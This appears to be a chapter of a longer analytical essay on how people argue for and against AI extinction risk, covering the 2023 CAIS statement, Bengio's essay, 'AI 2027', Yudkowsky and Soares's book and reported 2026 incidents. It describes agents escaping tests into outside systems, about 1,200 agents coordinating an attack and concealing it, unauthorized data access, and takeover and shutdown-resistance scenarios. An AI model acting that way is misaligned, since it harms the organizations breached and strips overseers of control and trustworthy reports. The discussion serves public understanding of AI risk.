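On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that journalists could hardly exaggerate. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger had suggested using a single sentence. An accompanying note explained that experts still found it difficult to speak up about the most severe risks. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 professors of AI, as well as the heads of OpenAI,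 Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

After the statement, it was much harder to say that only cranks worried about extinction. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. Reporters asked about the statement at the White House.

The statement doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, so people who fear a misaligned superintelligence and people who fear terrorists using chatbots could both sign it. Adding an explanation would probably have reduced the number of signatures. If, for example, each added claim had put off 15 percent of the remaining signatories, five claims would have left 44 percent of the original signatories (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44).

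The statement left out its reasoning, so readers can't check it as they can check the coffee robot argument. They have to decide how far to trust the people who signed it, which makes the signatories' motives relevant. Critics soon made the hype argument, pointing out that some signatories were still investing heavily in AI. Gebru and Torres blamed the ideologies they group under the label TESCREAL.

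A reader who shares these suspicions can disregard the executives. That still leaves Hinton, Bengio and most of the professors, which is strong evidence that the worry is common among experts, though not evidence about whether their reasons are good.

### Answering the objections one at a time

Bengio had once held some of the skeptics' views. In the BBC News article where Bryson asked for pictures of cubicles, he said that superintelligent systems were very far off, that there might be fundamental obstacles to building them, and that people should worry more about how humans abuse AI. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared. In July 2024 he published a long essay on his website, "Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously."

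Bengio's essay responds to each group of skeptics. Some think that human-level AI is impossible or centuries away. Others think that it will be kind, or that companies and existing laws will keep it safe. The essay also responds to people who think that talk of catastrophe harms work on human rights, that treaties are hopeless, or that the worry is a version of Pascal's wager. Bengio argues that nobody yet knows how to make a system smarter than people behave well, and that none of these objections makes it safe to build one before somebody knows how.

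This method suits readers who have a specific objection and would change their minds if they saw a good answer. It also gives them something to judge besides the author's character. But an essay of this length mostly attracts people who are already interested, so it can't do much for Sergio, the engineer who stops listening at the word "catastrophic."

Answering every objection is also harder than it looks. If a writer has a 90 percent chance of answering each of ten independent objections well, the chance of answering all ten well is only about 35 percent. A critic needs just one objection to succeed, but it must defeat a step the argument requires, and many objections don't. If Bengio is wrong about treaties, for example, the danger is no smaller, and people can do less about it. A writer could help readers by marking which objections would defeat the argument and which affect only the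 remedy.

### Writing out the scenario

People who hear that AI may escape human control often ask how this would happen. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues answered with "AI 2027," a month-by-month scenario. In it, a fictional American company uses its AI to speed up AI research, and each generation helps to build the next. One generation acquires goals its makers never intended. The makers see warning signs but keep going because they are afraid of losing to China.

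The scenario is much more specific than the extinction statement, so a skeptic can point to the step that seems wrong, such as how much an AI could speed up research. It also reached JD Vance, the US vice president, who said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Reading it evidently didn't settle the matter for him, since sixteen months later he was backing a president who called the danger a hoax.

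Readers also tend to remember the less important parts of a scenario. Pinker and Wennerberg both quoted the passage in which the AI kills nearly everyone, but the argument depends much more on the earlier steps, in which people hand over research to systems they can't check. The killing is the most cinematic part of the scenario and one of the easiest to replace, since an AI that had already taken control could dispose of people in many ways or leave them alive.

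Wennerberg suspects that the forecasters enjoy the apocalypse a little. He compares two of their alternative plans. In the one they prefer, people build superintelligence slowly and await it in 2040 with champagne at an "End Of The World Party". The plan to stop building it altogether gets a few short paragraphs, in which life goes on much as before.

His suspicion is about motives and doesn't affect the forecast. But he is right that scenario writers give the most space to whatever makes the best story. Readers who judge likelihood by how easily they can picture something may then overrate the dramatic endings. Writers could reduce this bias by giving a probability for each main step and sketching several endings at equal length, although fewer people would probably read the result.

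### Saying it bluntly

MIRI came to think that softened warnings were part of the problem. In a communications strategy published in 2024, it said it would try to persuade the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and would say plainly that it expected humanity to die otherwise. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the *New York Times* bestseller lists.

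Several reviewers responded to the authors' manner. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared the book to a Scientology manual. Grace Byron, in the *Washington Post*, thought it read like the work of two aggrieved patriarchs. Adam Becker, in a scathing review for *The Atlantic*, said the authors were wrong but accepted that they were earnest and not grifters. Few critics have credited the head of an AI company with the same sincerity. Steven Levy of *Wired* found the scenarios too bizarre to be true but admitted he couldn't be sure.

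The usual complaint about blunt warnings is that the speakers don't explain how the harm would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could predict them would play as well as Stockfish.

That is true of chess, where the rules are fixed, both sides start with equal forces, and Stockfish has a long record of wins. A superintelligence would have no such record, and it would start with almost nothing while people held the power plants and the armies. So the analogy explains why a forecaster can't supply the details, but it doesn't show that people would lose. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) quotes Soares describing an AI that begins with hardly any resources and ends up with its own nuclear weapons. The remark doesn't explain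 how the AI would get from one to the other, which is what skeptics want to know.

The same gap appears in Evan Hubinger's statement that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Buck Shlegeris was somewhat more specific in November 2026, when he gave perhaps a 20 percent chance that within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of related disasters such as wars and biological weapons. Wennerberg, who disliked the tone of both statements, thinks safety researchers have trained themselves to stay calm and think about extinction in the abstract, which most people find very strange.

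A blunt speaker could explain how the risk arises without saying much more. Hubinger, for instance, might have added that companies are starting to let AI do the research meant to find AI's faults. Listeners could then have asked whether that was true, which is a better question than whether he sounded upset.

### Pointing to what happened in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their agents had got out of tests and into other organizations' systems. Advocates of caution could now cite real incidents instead of relying on thought experiments. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) argued that denial was no longer possible. He compared the disclosures to seeing a cockroach in the kitchen, which suggests there are more behind the wall.

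His best evidence was a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack, written by outside researchers OpenAI had brought in. They found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and then tried to cover it up. One of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She feared that later groups of agents would be better at hiding their actions, so people might not get another warning this clear.

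Futrelle also said that the report, which records something that actually happened, reads like science fiction. People had used that comparison for years to dismiss warnings about AI.

The incidents refute the claim that AI agents would never work together against their makers' wishes, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction. Cotra's "50 percent" describes her impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring distance to a takeover. The comparison with cockroaches is also weaker than it sounds, because companies presumably searched harder after the first disclosure and would have found more incidents even if agents were misbehaving no more often than before.

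Korman, writing in *Quillette* ten days later, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He began with an OpenAI agent that had gained unauthorized access to a data portal run by Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI told the government 12 weeks later, in an email to a public inbox. Korman saw this as an ordinary danger that companies already know how to reduce. He argued that people who fear extinction make this danger worse, and concluded that the doomers "are the risk." In his view, they imagine a superintelligence that can defeat any security control, which makes security useless by definition and forces them to put all their hopes in alignment.

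Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, was equally impatient, calling the public debate "a real clown show" in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He dismissed as nonsense the fear that AI systems will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them, and rise up. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom argued for that scenario, which is the plot of *R.U.R.* Kaplan considered AI agents a more serious matter than chatbots, which he compared to a dog that can bark but not bite. He wanted people to focus on near-term dangers such as weak cybersecurity, and on who is liable when a product does harm.

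Some simple arithmetic shows how much of this is a real disagreement. Let *N* be the number of times that people run an agent, *a* the share of runs in which it attempts something forbidden, and *f* the share of attempts that security fails to stop. The expected number of incidents is then

*N* × *a* × *f*.

If an agent runs a million times, attempts something forbidden once in 1,000 runs, and security misses one attempt in 100, there will be 10 incidents. Security that is ten times better would reduce that to 1, and so would training that makes attempts ten times rarer. For agents like these, Korman is right that security matters as much as alignment, and companies can probably improve it sooner.

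If agents become so good at breaking in that security stops almost nothing, *f* is close to 1. The same million runs then produce about 1,000 incidents, and the only way to reduce them is to make agents attempt fewer forbidden things. Korman quotes an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon, who holds this position, as an example of what is wrong with the field. Roon was talking about the long run and Korman about the present, so both could be right. Their real disagreement is about how quickly *f* will rise, which a few months of incidents can't show.

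Korman's criticism would be stronger if he could show that companies neglected security because they were thinking about superintelligence, since a company rushing to release products might neglect it too. In the meantime, a law requiring good security and prompt disclosure would address his main complaint and partly provide the aggressive regulation Futrelle wants.

Relying on incidents also means that the warning comes only after something has gone wrong. If a year then passes without another incident, people may conclude that the danger has gone, although Cotra feared that the most dangerous agents would be the hardest to catch.

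### Giving up the money

Some people have tried to answer the motive argument by giving up what critics say they gain. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the best-known example. Futrelle reports that within days two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, gave similar warnings and announced that they were leaving to join the testing organization METR.

Resigning can show that a speaker is sincere, but it ends the speaker's access to the company. Someone who leaves in September can't report on the model that the company trains in December. A resignation also reveals little about the people who stay. If three people out of 2,000 resign in alarm, the public learns that those three were frightened, but the other 1,997 may be calm or may be staying because they need the income. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and can still see what it is doing, but critics can point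 to his salary as a reason to doubt his sincerity.

Organizations can disclose who funds them. Suppose ten groups issue the same warning and seven of them have the same main donor. If that donor chose groups that already agreed with each other, a reader might sensibly count the seven as one voice, for a total of four. Without disclosure, the reader would count ten. But disclosure also gives opponents material for an attack. If only one side of the debate discloses its funding, it will look more compromised than the other, even if it has fewer conflicts of interest.

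### Precision, vividness and credibility

Advocates want a message that is exact, easy to picture and hard to distrust, but improving one of these qualities usually weakens another. The table shows three ways to state the claim about shutdown.

| Version | What it does well | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| A system that values continuing above stopping will tend to choose actions that keep it running. | Anyone can check the reasoning. | "So what?" |
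| An AI that manages a power grid locks out the engineers who come to switch it off. | People will remember it. | "I've seen that film." |
| A hundred professors warn that AI systems may resist being shut down. | It shows that informed people are worried. | "Who pays them?" |

The first version could still draw a useful technical objection, such as that engineers can make a system value stopping. Asking about money is also a fairly reasonable reply to the third, because that sentence contains nothing else to examine.

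Small examples avoid part of the trade-off. Russell's coffee robot and the vase are easy to picture, their reasoning is simple enough to check, and they are less likely to bring to mind a war between humans and machines. But they don't convey how much might be at stake, since a broken vase is a minor loss. To convey that, an advocate has to argue that a much more capable system would fail in the same way and that people couldn't correct it in time. LeCun and Pinker reject this part of the argument.
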